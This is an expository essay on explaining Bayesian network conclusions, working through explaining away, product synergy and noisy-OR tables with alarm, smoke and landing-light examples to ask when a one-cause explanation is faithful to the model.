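# One-Cause Explanations of Probabilistic Inference: How Short an Explanation Can Be and Still Be Faithful

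## Bayesian networks and the ways their conclusions can be explained

When a householder asks whether someone has broken in, a program might explain, "The earthquake set off the alarm, so a burglary is less likely." Many programs that answer such questions use a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of probabilities. People use these networks in medicine, law, defence and agriculture. The program calculates its answer from the tables, while the explanation gives only one cause and one effect, joined by "so". Most people would probably find the explanation clear and accept it, but it may not accurately describe what the program computed.

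### How a network reaches a conclusion

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, described the basic parts of a Bayesian network. Each variable stands for something uncertain, such as whether a burglary has happened. An arrow from one variable to another marks a direct influence, and the first variable is called a parent of the second. No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If a variable has no parents, the table just gives the probability of each of its values.

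The alarm example has three yes-or-no variables. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to alarm, and there is no arrow between the two of them. Suppose that the chance of a burglary is 0.01, that the chance of an earthquake is 0.02, and that the alarm has this table (all of these are made-up figures, for easy arithmetic):

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
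| no | no | 0.001 |
| yes | no | 0.95 |
| no | yes | 0.30 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 |

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The probability of a burglary, no earthquake and a sounding alarm, for instance, is 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.00931. The graph saves space because without it, as Pearl observed, *n* yes-or-no variables would need a single table with 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, which is more than a billion for thirty variables.

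A finding is a variable whose value someone has observed and entered into the network. The target is the variable the user asks about, here burglary. Its probability is called the prior before the findings are entered and the posterior afterward. The prior of a burglary is 1 percent. Once the user enters the alarm as a finding, only the states in which the alarm sounds remain possible. Their probabilities add up to 0.01641, and the states with a burglary make up 0.00950 of that, so the posterior is 58 percent. If the user also enters an earthquake, two states remain, one with a burglary (0.000194) and one without (0.00594), and the posterior drops to 3 percent. This is called explaining away: confirming one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another. Whether it occurs depends on the numbers in the table.

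Adding up states is impractical in a large network, so Pearl proposed message passing. Each variable sends its neighbours a few numbers that summarise the findings on its own side of the graph, and each neighbour combines them with its table and passes the result on until the numbers stop changing. In the alarm example, the message from alarm to burglary is a pair of numbers, the probability of the alarm if there was a burglary and the probability if there was not. These are 0.9504 and 0.00698 at first, then 0.97 and 0.30 once the earthquake is certain. A printout of such pairs is complete and correct, but a householder would learn almost nothing from it.

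Showing people the network itself is not much better. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, point out that the graph can mislead, because findings change probabilities against the direction of the arrows as well as along them. The alarm raises the probability of a burglary although the arrow runs from burglary to alarm. Many people also don't understand conditional probability well enough to use the tables. Dependencies can change as findings are entered, too. Burglary and earthquake, for example, are independent until somebody enters the alarm, which makes them dependent. The program therefore has to produce an explanation that differs from what it stores, and the first difficulty is deciding what that explanation should be about.

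### The event, the model and the conclusion

Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, separate three things that a user may want explained.

The user may want to know why the observed event happened. The usual answer from a Bayesian network is the most probable combination of values for the unobserved variables. When the alarm is the only finding, that combination is a burglary and no earthquake, at 57 percent. An earthquake and no burglary has a probability of 36 percent, but a program that reported only the most probable combination would omit it. Lacave and Díez remark that methods of this kind aim to find the most probable combination and do not try to show why it is more probable than the others.

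A user may instead ask what the model contains. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe a program that turns a network's tables into sentences such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." Such descriptions help a network's builders find mistakes in it and can teach novices about the subject.

Finally, the user may want to know why the model reached its conclusion, that is, how the findings changed the target's probability from its prior to its posterior. Lacave and Díez also include here why the model did not reach a conclusion the user expected, and what it would have concluded from other findings. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) has since added decisions as a fourth object of explanation, but the householder has asked only for a probability.

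The sentence about the earthquake answers two of these requests. The first part, "The earthquake set off the alarm", explains an event, and the second, "a burglary is less likely", states a conclusion of the model. The word "so" makes the explanation of the event look like the full reason for the conclusion, but it is only part of the reason. Calculating the drop from 58 percent to 3 also requires the prior probability of a burglary, the chance that an earthquake alone triggers the alarm, and the chance that the alarm sounds when both causes are present. These figures matter little to someone who only wants to know what the noise was.

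The field's own vocabulary makes it easy to confuse explaining an event with explaining a conclusion about it. Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, gives the example of a child with bruises. Learning that the child has haemophilia is enough to explain the bruises, and this lowers the probability of physical abuse. But haemophilia does not explain why that probability fell as far as it did, or establish whether it fell far enough to drop the matter. Tešić compares the two kinds of explanation to what happens in court, where "The defendant killed him" would explain a death, but a judge will usually want the prosecution to show how the evidence bears on the defendant's guilt. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, draws a similar line between "world" explanations, such as how the heart works, and "decision" explanations, which concern the steps behind a program's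 answer.

### Traces and composed explanations

The obvious way to explain a conclusion to a user is to show the computation behind it. Early expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules, did roughly this. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infectious diseases and recommending treatment, let a doctor type WHY to learn why it had asked a question or HOW to learn how it had reached a conclusion. It replied with an English translation of the rules it was using. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, note that it was very hard to get a coherent argument from MYCIN when many rules were chained together.

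Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), who worked on the project, made much the same complaint in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. MYCIN's explanations usually relied on a single rule. They described part of the reasoning accurately, but a user who wanted all of it had to ask to see every rule. By contrast, a system called BLAH summarised an entire chain of reasoning in one statement, using a pattern drawn from studies of how people explain decisions and plans to each other.

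Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that shortened causal chains to suit the user. Their example runs through eight concepts, from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. A user who reported little expertise got two steps: the gland raises the calcium in the blood, and the calcium causes the stones. A user who asked for more detail also saw the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. Every omitted step lies between two that remain, but omitting it is safe only because each concept in the chain has a single cause. Wallis and Shortliffe mention in a caption that parathyroid hormone also makes the kidney retain calcium, which works against the rise in urinary calcium. Asking for more detail would not have revealed this effect, because they had left it out of the chain.

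All of these are traces, which are complete or shortened records of the computation. A program or a person writes a composed explanation after the result is known, without reading it off the steps of the computation. Critics call such explanations concocted. Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in favour of composing them in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. They thought existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it, because they were little more than traces. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning and add further information. Their prototype, REX, filtered clues about the expert system's reasoning and passed them to a separate module, which built a justification from its own store of explanatory knowledge. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production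 Plans*, took the idea further with a system that reconstructs possible lines of reasoning without relying on a trace.

The argument for doing this is that human experts do it too. According to Wick, experts often cannot recall how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they piece together an account from partial memory and textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Trying separately to justify a rule that a system has learned may also reveal exceptions to it.

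But Wick also allows that when the system's own method is too complicated for a user, the explanation could use a simpler one. Composing an explanation this way is risky because the two methods can agree on the current case and disagree on the next, and the user will then have learned a rule that the system does not follow. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to expose errors in the program's reasoning, assure users that the reasoning is logical, persuade them to accept unexpected advice, and teach them. A composed explanation can assure and persuade users but be useless for exposing errors.

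The need to compose an explanation, rather than repeat the system's steps, is greater with Bayesian networks than with rules. A rule at least resembles something an expert might say, but a network's calculations follow probability theory and do not imitate human reasoning. Lacave and Díez think this makes them harder to explain. They describe an attempt by Sember and Zukerman to put single steps of message passing into words, which produced sentences saying roughly that belief in something had grown because its causal support had grown. Readers need to know the method already to understand such sentences, and the technique works only in networks without loops, which excludes most real networks.

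Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about a small problem. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance's house when he starts to sneeze, perhaps from a cold and perhaps from an allergy to cats. He then notices paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog bark next door. Most people judged a cold about as likely as not at first, less likely after the paw prints, and more likely again after the bark, because the dog could account for the prints. In a network of this problem with the figures Henrion and Druzdzel give, the probability of a cold is 52 percent after the sneezing, 27 percent after the paw prints, and 45 percent after the bark. Most people therefore changed their judgments in the right direction each time, without doing anything like the exact computation.

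They did it in two ways. Some traced the effect of each piece of evidence from one event to the next. More often they compared a few complete stories, such as one in which Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog made the prints. Comparing every possible story would be exact. Comparing only the most probable few can be a good approximation, but it can also lead to severe bias if it leaves out a likely story. An explanation in either style would be composed, and here it would also have been right about the model. Knowing that an explanation was composed is therefore not enough to tell whether it is honest.

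### What an explanation can be faithful to

An explanation of this kind can be faithful by agreeing with the steps of the algorithm, the probabilities in the model, or the world.

A programmer hunting for a bug needs an explanation that agrees with the steps of the computation. A faulty argument can reach the right answer by accident, as Lacave and Díez point out, and checking only the answer will not catch it. But agreement with the steps is a poor general standard for Bayesian networks, because exact algorithms reach the same posterior through different steps. *Probability Propagation* (Shafer and Shenoy, 1990) presents a method that does not use conditional probabilities. These can help people interpret the intermediate results, but computing them takes divisions that the final answer does not require. Adding up the states of the alarm example by hand also gives 3 percent. An explanation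 that matched one of these computations step by step would misdescribe the others, even though they share the same model, findings and conclusion.

The householder ultimately cares about agreement with the world, which no network can guarantee. The tables may be wrong, and the arrows are less informative than they look. Renooij, in *Explainable AI and the user*, warns that networks with different graphs, and different apparent causes, can represent exactly the same probabilities. The arrow from burglary to alarm could be reversed without changing any answer, provided that the network also gained an arrow from earthquake to burglary and new tables to match. The words "set off" are therefore justified only if whoever built the network drew its arrows from causes to effects, which the probabilities alone cannot show.

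Using the world as the standard has another problem. Suppose the real alarm hardly ever responds to earthquakes and the 0.30 in the table is a mistake. An explanation that correctly described the real alarm would hide why the program dismissed the burglary, while one that described the table would give the householder a chance to object.

That leaves the probabilities in the model, so from here on an explanation is faithful if it agrees with how the model relates the findings to the conclusion. This standard is the same whichever exact algorithm is used. Anyone who has the network can check an explanation by removing or changing a finding, computing the new posterior, and comparing it with what the explanation leads a reader to expect. How much disagreement to tolerate is a separate question, and answering it requires a way to measure disagreement. One drawback of the standard is that a perfectly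 faithful explanation of a bad model will be false about the world.

The householder's sentence gets the direction right by this standard, because confirming the earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary from 58 percent to 3. But the sentence leaves the baseline unclear. Someone who takes it to mean "less likely than before the program had any findings" has been misled. That prior probability is 1 percent, and a burglary is still about three times as likely as that with both the alarm and the earthquake entered.

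## When confirming one cause lowers belief in another

Confirming the earthquake lowered the probability of a burglary because of the numbers in the alarm's table. With different numbers on the same graph, it could have raised that probability, and the explanation "so a burglary is less likely" would have been false.

### How a shared effect links its causes

Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, illustrate explaining away with a wet pavement. The wet pavement makes it more likely that the sprinkler is on and more likely that it is raining. Anyone who then sees the sprinkler running has less reason to think it is raining. Pearl and Russell considered this pattern especially hard to reproduce naturally in rule-based systems. Such a system would have to weaken its rule leading from wet pavement to rain whenever it used a separate rule to conclude that the sprinkler was on. Explaining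 away requires a manifestation to have more than one possible cause, and Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, had extended tree-shaped networks to allow this.

Statisticians have found the same effect in samples. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, retell an example in which some guests develop a fever after a party, either from tainted sandwiches or from a flu they already had. Eating the sandwiches is unrelated to having the flu. But among the guests with a fever, anyone who skipped the sandwiches must have had the flu, so eating the sandwiches and having the flu are negatively associated. This is called Berkson's paradox, or collider bias, because fever is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics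 and Psychology* (2026) classes explaining away as a special case of this bias.

Collider bias can go in either direction. Berkson's 1946 examples were diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder, which are independent in the general population but both make a hospital stay more likely. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the association among hospital patients can be negative or positive, depending on how the two conditions combine to put people in hospital.

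### Causes that work separately

Explaining away is guaranteed when each cause can produce the effect on its own and neither helps nor hinders the other. The standard table for this situation is the noisy-OR. Each cause has a strength *v*, the probability that it is enough to produce the effect when it is present. There may also be a leak *ℓ*, the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. The effect fails to occur only if the leak and every cause that is present all fail to produce it, so

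$$P(E \mid \text{causes present}) = 1-(1-\ell)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-v_i)$$

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have strength 0.8 and there is no leak. When both happen, the alarm stays silent with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it sounds with probability 0.96.

In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) call the noisy-OR the most widely used way of filling in such tables. One attraction is that it needs only eleven numbers for an effect with ten possible causes, where a full table would need 1,024. Critics have objected that it may not always be realistic, because causes sometimes strengthen or block one another.

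### The exact condition

Let *A* and *B* be independent causes of an observed effect *E*. Let *p*<sub>11</sub> be the probability of *E* when both causes are present, *p*<sub>10</sub> when only *A* is, *p*<sub>01</sub> when only *B* is, and *p*<sub>00</sub> when neither is. The question is whether confirming *A* makes *B* less probable.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that *B* is present divided by the probability that it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a finding are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the finding's probability with *B* to its probability without *B*. This ratio is *p*<sub>11</sub>/*p*<sub>10</sub> if *A* is present and *p*<sub>01</sub>/*p*<sub>00</sub> if *A* is absent. The prior odds of *B* are the same in both cases because the causes are independent.

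Before anyone knows about *A*, the probability of *B* is a weighted average of its values in those two cases:

$$P(B\mid E)=P(A\mid E)\,P(B\mid E,A)+P(\text{not }A\mid E)\,P(B\mid E,\text{not }A)$$

An average lies between the things it averages. Confirming *A* therefore lowers the probability of *B* exactly when *B* is less probable with *A* present than with *A* absent, which means when *p*<sub>11</sub>/*p*<sub>10</sub> is less than *p*<sub>01</sub>/*p*<sub>00</sub>. Multiplying out gives the condition:

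$$p_{11}\,p_{00} < p_{10}\,p_{01}$$

If the left side is larger, confirming *A* raises the probability of *B*. If the two sides are equal, it changes nothing.

For a noisy-OR, the left side minus the right side simplifies to −(1 − *ℓ*)*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub>. This is negative whenever both causes have nonzero strength and the leak alone is not certain to produce the effect.

The priors have dropped out, so they don't affect the direction of the change (provided that neither cause is certain or impossible to begin with), but they do affect its size. Tešić notes that explaining away usually shrinks as the causes become more common, and that with very high priors an experimenter would probably not detect it.

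### The alarm and the smoke

To make the comparison between two tables fair, every cause here has a prior of 0.10 instead of the earlier 0.01 for a burglary and 0.02 for an earthquake. The alarm example keeps the noisy-OR figures above. The other example comes from Henrion and Druzdzel. In it, flammable material and an ignition source together can start a fire, which makes smoke, though smoke can also come from elsewhere. The figures in both columns are again invented.

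| | Alarm | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to be confirmed (*A*) | earthquake | flammable material |
| Other cause (*B*) | burglary | ignition source |
| *p*<sub>00</sub> (neither) | 0 | 0.02 |
| *p*<sub>10</sub> and *p*<sub>01</sub> (one alone) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *p*<sub>11</sub> (both) | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| *p*<sub>11</sub> × *p*<sub>00</sub> | 0 | 0.018 |
| *p*<sub>10</sub> × *p*<sub>01</sub> | 0.64 | 0.01 |
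| Prior of *B* | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of *B* after the effect | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Probability of *B* after the effect and *A* | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The alarm sounds in three states: a burglary alone (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072), an earthquake alone (also 0.072) and both together (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.0096). These probabilities add up to 0.1536, of which the two states with a burglary make up 0.0816, or 53 percent. Confirming the earthquake rules out a burglary alone. The two remaining states also add up to 0.0816, but only 0.0096 of that includes a burglary, so the probability of a burglary falls to 12 percent, slightly above the prior of 10 percent.

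Smoke can occur in all four states. The probability that it occurs with both causes present is 0.009, with each cause alone 0.009, and with neither 0.0162. The probability of an ignition source given smoke is then 0.018 out of 0.0432, or 42 percent. Confirming the flammable material leaves two equally probable states, only one of which includes an ignition source, so the probability rises to 50 percent.

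The ratios in the derivation show why the two cases differ. If there has been an earthquake, a burglary raises the chance of an alarm only from 0.8 to 0.96, so the alarm is weak evidence of a burglary. If there has been no earthquake, the alarm could not have sounded without a burglary. In the smoke example, an ignition source makes smoke nine times as likely when there is flammable material, but only five times as likely when there is none. Finding the material therefore makes smoke stronger evidence of an ignition source.

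Tešić gives the correct inequality but also accepts that it holds whenever both causes make the effect more likely. The smoke table is a counterexample. Each cause alone makes smoke five times as likely as it is with neither, but confirming one raises the probability of the other.

Whether confirming one cause raises or lowers the probability of the other depends on whether their combined effect is larger or smaller than the product of their separate effects. Nguyen and colleagues reach the same condition from epidemiology and interpret it as a statement about interaction. If each cause alone multiplies the chance of smoke by five, two causes that did not interact in this sense would multiply it by twenty-five, from 0.02 to 0.5. The actual chance with both causes present is 0.9, so confirming one cause raises the probability of the other. If it were exactly 0.5, confirming one cause would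 leave the probability of the other unchanged.

This standard is stricter than it may sound. Suppose the two causes together produce smoke with probability 0.4. They still reinforce each other in the everyday sense, because adding their separate contributions to the background rate would give only 0.18. But 0.4 is below 0.5, so explaining away occurs, and confirming the material lowers the probability of an ignition source from 34 percent to 31 percent. Knowing only that the causes "work together" is therefore not enough to predict which way the probability will move.

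### Product synergy

Henrion and Druzdzel published the condition in the same paper as their study of Harry's sneezing. They wrote that explaining away had often been discussed informally, but that apparently no one had specified precisely when it applies. Their theorem covers yes-or-no variables and an effect that has definitely occurred. If the effect has other parents, the inequality must hold for every combination of their values. They contrasted this condition with Michael Wellman's earlier definition of synergy, which compares the sums *p*<sub>11</sub> + *p*<sub>00</sub> and *p*<sub>10</sub> + *p*<sub>01</sub>. In the example with 0.4, *p*<sub>11</sub> + *p*<sub>00</sub> is the larger sum, but *p*<sub>11</sub>*p*<sub>00</sub> is not the larger product.

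Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, named the property product synergy and gave a more general analysis that includes effects someone believes in but has not observed. Negative product synergy produces explaining away, and positive product synergy produces the opposite. They also used product synergy to justify Occam's razor in diagnosis, because a program can prune its search for likely diagnoses where one cause reduces the need for others. If the search pruned the state with both causes in the two examples, it would discard 6 percent of the probability after the alarm and 21 percent after the smoke, where that state is as probable as the state with either cause alone.

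The general definition allows variables with more than two values and gives each value of the effect its own product synergy. This matters even for a yes-or-no effect, because with the same table, finding flammable material raises the probability of an ignition source if there is smoke and lowers it if there is none. Without smoke, the comparison uses the probabilities of no smoke, and 0.1 × 0.98 is far less than 0.9 × 0.9. Finding flammable material then lowers the probability of an ignition source from 9 percent to 1 percent, since the two together would very probably have produced smoke.

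Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, a conference paper from 1993, found a gap in this definition. It checks the inequality separately for each value of the effect's other parents, but often nobody has observed those parents. Their counterexample adds a third cause, *X*:

| | *p*<sub>11</sub> | *p*<sub>10</sub> and *p*<sub>01</sub> | *p*<sub>00</sub> | Direction |
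|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.6 | falls |
| *X* absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 | falls |
| *X* unobserved, probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 | rises |

Whichever value *X* has, confirming *A* lowers the probability of *B*. When *X* is unobserved, the model averages each entry over the two values of *X*, and confirming *A* then raises the probability of *B* because 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5. This reversal can happen because the condition multiplies entries, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. Druzdzel and Henrion therefore proposed a stronger definition, which requires the inequality to hold for every possible distribution of the unobserved parents. They also showed that a noisy-OR always meets it.

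### What the graph leaves open

The alarm network and the smoke network have the same graph, with two causes, one effect and no arrow between the causes. The graph shows that the causes are independent until someone observes the effect, and that they may become dependent afterwards. It does not show the direction of that dependence, or even whether it arises, since the causes stay independent if the table makes the two products equal.

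A reader also can't tell from the variables' labels whether confirming one cause will lower belief in another. If the network's builder replaced "flammable material is present" with "the area is clear of flammable material", the model would be equivalent, but confirming the new variable would lower the probability of an ignition source. A program that used the wording of explaining away for every pair of causes with a shared effect would describe the alarm example correctly but not the smoke example. To choose the right wording, it has to check the table, the observed value of the effect and whatever is known about the other causes. It can skip this check only if the table is a noisy-OR and the effect has occurred.

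### When the effect is known only indirectly

In the textbook version of the alarm example, which *Probabilistic Reasoning* credits to Pearl, the householder is at work and relies on neighbours to phone if they hear the alarm. A call is evidence of the alarm but does not prove it. Learning of a call still makes burglary and earthquake dependent, because a consequence of a common effect is itself a common effect of the same causes, as *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) explains. The same condition therefore applies, with the probabilities of a call in place of the probabilities of an alarm.

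Suppose a neighbour phones with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds and 0.1 if it does not. The call raises the probability of a burglary from 10 percent to 34, and confirming the earthquake lowers it to 12. This fall is smaller than the fall from 53 percent when the alarm is certain, which agrees with the prediction Cruz and colleagues derive for a noisy-OR. Uncertainty can also strengthen the link between causes. If a smoke detector is as reliable as the neighbour, confirming the flammable material after the detector goes off raises the probability of an ignition source from 18 percent to 34, a bigger rise than when the smoke is certain.

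Druzdzel and Henrion measure the strength of indirect evidence by a ratio *L*, the probability of the evidence if the effect occurred divided by its probability if it did not. For the neighbour and the detector, *L* is 9. When *L* is greater than 1 and all the variables are yes-or-no, the direction depends on the sign of

$$(p_{11}+p_{00}-p_{10}-p_{01})+(L-1)(p_{11}p_{00}-p_{10}p_{01})$$

A negative result means explaining away. The sums matter more when the evidence is weak, and the products when it is strong. For the alarm both parts are negative and for the smoke both are positive, so the direction is the same however reliable the evidence is. But if the two causes together produce smoke with probability 0.4, the sums contribute 0.22 and the products −0.002 × (*L* − 1), so explaining away occurs only when *L* is above 111. Finding flammable material should lower the probability of an ignition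 source from 34 to 31 percent for someone who sees the smoke, but raise it from 16 to 21 percent for someone who has only heard the detector.

Confirming one cause can also raise belief in another when the evidence against the effect is uncertain. If the householder knows for certain that the alarm did not sound, the probability of a burglary is 2 percent, and news of an earthquake does not change it under a noisy-OR model. If the householder knows only that the neighbour has not phoned, the probability is about 3 percent, and news of an earthquake raises it to 5 percent. The earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm did sound and the neighbour failed to call, so the missing call is weaker evidence against a burglary.

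## What a one-cause explanation leaves out, and when that misleads

The explanation "The earthquake set off the alarm, so a burglary is less likely" leaves out the probabilities that determine whether it is true and any other possible causes of the alarm. Such omissions can make an explanation useless, though some hardly matter.

### What the speaker asserts

A one-cause explanation attributes a result to a single cause and omits the other causes and their interactions. The result may be the target's posterior or the change from its prior. The program names one variable and joins it to the result with "because" or "so". The householder's sentence fits this definition even though it mentions two possible causes of the alarm, because burglary appears in it only as the target.

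Anyone who gives this explanation asserts that an earthquake set off the alarm and that a burglary has become less likely as a result. They also suggest, without asserting it, that the earthquake was enough on its own and that no other cause needs attention. They could add "Of course, there may have been a burglar as well" without contradicting themselves, so they haven't ruled a burglar out. But adding "Of course, a burglary is now more likely" would contradict what they asserted. The explanation leaves out how far the probability of a burglary fell, how reliably earthquakes trigger the alarm, and what else could have triggered it.

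Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, a workshop paper from 1989, called their own program's explanations "concocted" because they addressed one aspect of a result and ignored other events that might affect it, including interactions among the hypotheses that the program had set aside.

### Omissions in order of harm

The mildest omission is a small remaining probability, such as the 12 percent chance of a burglary once the earthquake is known in the alarm example with priors of 0.10. Most of that 12 percent is the prior. Given the alarm and the earthquake, the chance that the earthquake was enough to set off the alarm is 0.8/0.816, or 98 percent. If it was enough, the alarm is no evidence about burglars, and the probability of a burglary stays at its prior of 10 percent. In the other 2 percent of cases, a burglar must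 have set off the alarm. The total is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1, or 12 percent. A listener who concludes that the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary is wrong by only two percentage points, while one who concludes that there was no burglary is wrong by twelve, mostly because they ignore the prior chance of a burglary, which the earthquake doesn't change.

A remainder of this size can still matter. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that in medicine an improbable story that ends in death may deserve a mention more than a likelier one with less serious consequences. A small remainder can also change the conclusion in a close case, as it does in their program's explanation of Harry's sneezing. The program names two stories, a cold with no cat (47 percent) and an allergy to a cat with no cold (48 percent), and groups the rest as "other less probable scenario(s)". That group includes the story in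 which Harry has both a cold and an allergy, which Henrion and Druzdzel consider negligible. On the two named stories alone, a cold would be slightly less likely than not, but the program puts it at 52 percent because it also counts the unnamed stories. The program's arithmetic is right, but a reader could not reach its conclusion by comparing the two named stories.

Small rivals can also add up. Suppose the alarm has five possible causes besides the earthquake, a burglary and four others, each with a prior of 0.10 and a strength of 0.8. After the alarm and the earthquake, each of the five has a probability of only 11 percent, so a program could reasonably leave any one of them out. The probability that none is present is

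$$\frac{0.9^5\times 0.8}{1-0.2\times 0.92^5}=0.54$$

so the chance that at least one is also present is about 46 percent, even though the earthquake seems to account for the alarm. Most of this comes from the priors, since at least one of the five would be present 41 percent of the time with no alarm at all. The omission is therefore harmless to a householder who is asking only about burglars. It does mislead someone who takes the explanation to mean that nothing else is wrong.

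In the smoke example, a one-cause explanation of the same form gets the direction wrong. "The flammable material accounts for the smoke, so an ignition source is less likely" is false because of how the two causes interact, and describing the material alone more precisely would not fix it.

Sometimes no single cause accounts for the result. Suppose a landing light has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, each of which is up half the time, independently of the other. The light is on with probability 0.9 when exactly one switch is up, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Before any findings, the program gives a 50 percent chance that the light is on. Finding only that the upstairs switch is up, or only that the downstairs switch is down, leaves the chance at 50 percent. Both findings together raise it to 90 percent, so the whole rise comes from their combination. A program that entered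 the findings one at a time would attribute the whole rise to whichever it entered last.

"The light is on because the upstairs switch is up" may still be a good explanation of the event, because with the downstairs switch where it is, moving the upstairs one would very probably have turned the light off. But the sentence does not explain why the program assigns a high probability to the light being on. The position of the upstairs switch gives no reason to expect that unless the position of the downstairs switch is also known.

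Naming more causes does not always help. Yap, Tan and Pang (2011), in *Explaining Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, discuss a network that predicts whether someone will watch a film from whether the person has time, money and a friend to go with. A typical explanation gives the probability before any findings, then after each finding alone, then the final probability. Yap and colleagues object that such a list hides how the three factors interact. For the landing light, the list would be 50, 50, 50 and 90 percent. These figures are correct, but a reader could not tell from them why the last one is so high.

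### The case that these explanations mislead

The argument against one-cause explanations is roughly that listeners will make wrong predictions when a finding changes, because they take the named cause to be sufficient, or to be the only cause, and in the model it is neither.

Experiments would have to settle how listeners read such sentences, but ordinary usage gives the claim some support. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, points out that talk of "the cause" of something suggests that there is only one. Even "a cause" may suggest that the speaker has been selective. Lewis thinks it would be strange, though not false, to call the availability of petrol a cause of a car crash. But listeners who already know how something works are harder to mislead. People who hear that a fire started because someone dropped a match don't conclude that fires need no fuel. The householder, though, has probably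 never seen the alarm's table and so cannot fill in what the program left out.

The claim about the model is usually but not always true. If an earthquake always set off the alarm, with a strength of 1 instead of 0.8, confirming the earthquake would return the probability of a burglary to exactly 10 percent. Someone who took the earthquake to be sufficient in the model would then be right. It still would not necessarily be the only cause, since a burglar might also have been in the house.

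Whether the listener then predicts wrongly depends on how the causes combine. The table shows what happens when the listener treats the named cause as the complete explanation and then learns something new.

| Example | News | What the listener expects | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, two causes | there was no earthquake | a burglary becomes more likely | rises from 12 to 100 percent |
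| Alarm, six causes | there was no earthquake | a burglary becomes more likely | rises from 11 to 25 percent |
| Smoke | there was no flammable material | an ignition source becomes more likely | falls from 50 to 36 percent |
| Landing light | someone moves the downstairs switch up | the light stays on | falls from 90 to 10 percent |

In both alarm networks, the listener gets the direction right but may get the size wrong. The explanation is identical for both networks, so a listener who decides that it must have been a burglar after all will be right about one and badly wrong about the other. For the smoke and the landing light, the listener gets even the direction wrong. The argument therefore succeeds against one-cause explanations when causes interact in these ways, but when causes work separately, it shows only that listeners will misjudge amounts.

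A fuller explanation may not lead to better predictions, although the argument also tends to assume that it would. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, participants learned the causal structure of some unfamiliar categories and then judged how probable various features were. Their judgments departed from those of a Bayesian network partly because they ignored relevant variables in the structure they had learned. Listing every cause may therefore not stop people from reasoning with only one.

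### The defence that every explanation selects

A defender of one-cause explanations can reply that nobody has ever given a complete causal explanation of anything. In "Of the Law of Universal Causation", a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produce it. If someone eats a certain dish and dies, people blame the dish, but the death may also have required a particular constitution, state of health and perhaps even state of the atmosphere. Mill saw no scientific basis for singling out one condition as the cause and called the way people do it "capricious". A later chapter describes the assumption that each effect has one cause as a simplification adopted to make the methods of inquiry easier to present.

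Mill accepted that people may omit a condition if the listener will understand it anyway, or if leaving it out does no harm for the purpose at hand. Someone who explains that a man died because his foot slipped on a ladder need not add that he had weight, although he would not have fallen without it.

Lewis goes further and defines explaining an event as giving some information about its causal history. A car crash may have an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner among its causes, and each of these has causes of its own. One person blames the tyre, another the drink, and a third the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. On Lewis's view, they may agree about what caused the crash and disagree only about which part of its history matters most for some inquiry. Every such explanation is partial, so naming only the earthquake is an ordinary way to explain the alarm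 and involves no false claim about it.

Others have argued that the choice of cause is less arbitrary than Mill thought. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that courts rely on an everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions", in which people pick out as the cause whatever is abnormal or deliberately chosen. Lipton reports in *Causation Outside the Law* that they regarded this distinction as often one of fact, not legal policy. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that recent experimental psychology supports both the abnormality and the deliberate-choice criteria. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, seeks a principled basis for choosing a cause in a trade-off between an explanation's abstraction and its stability.

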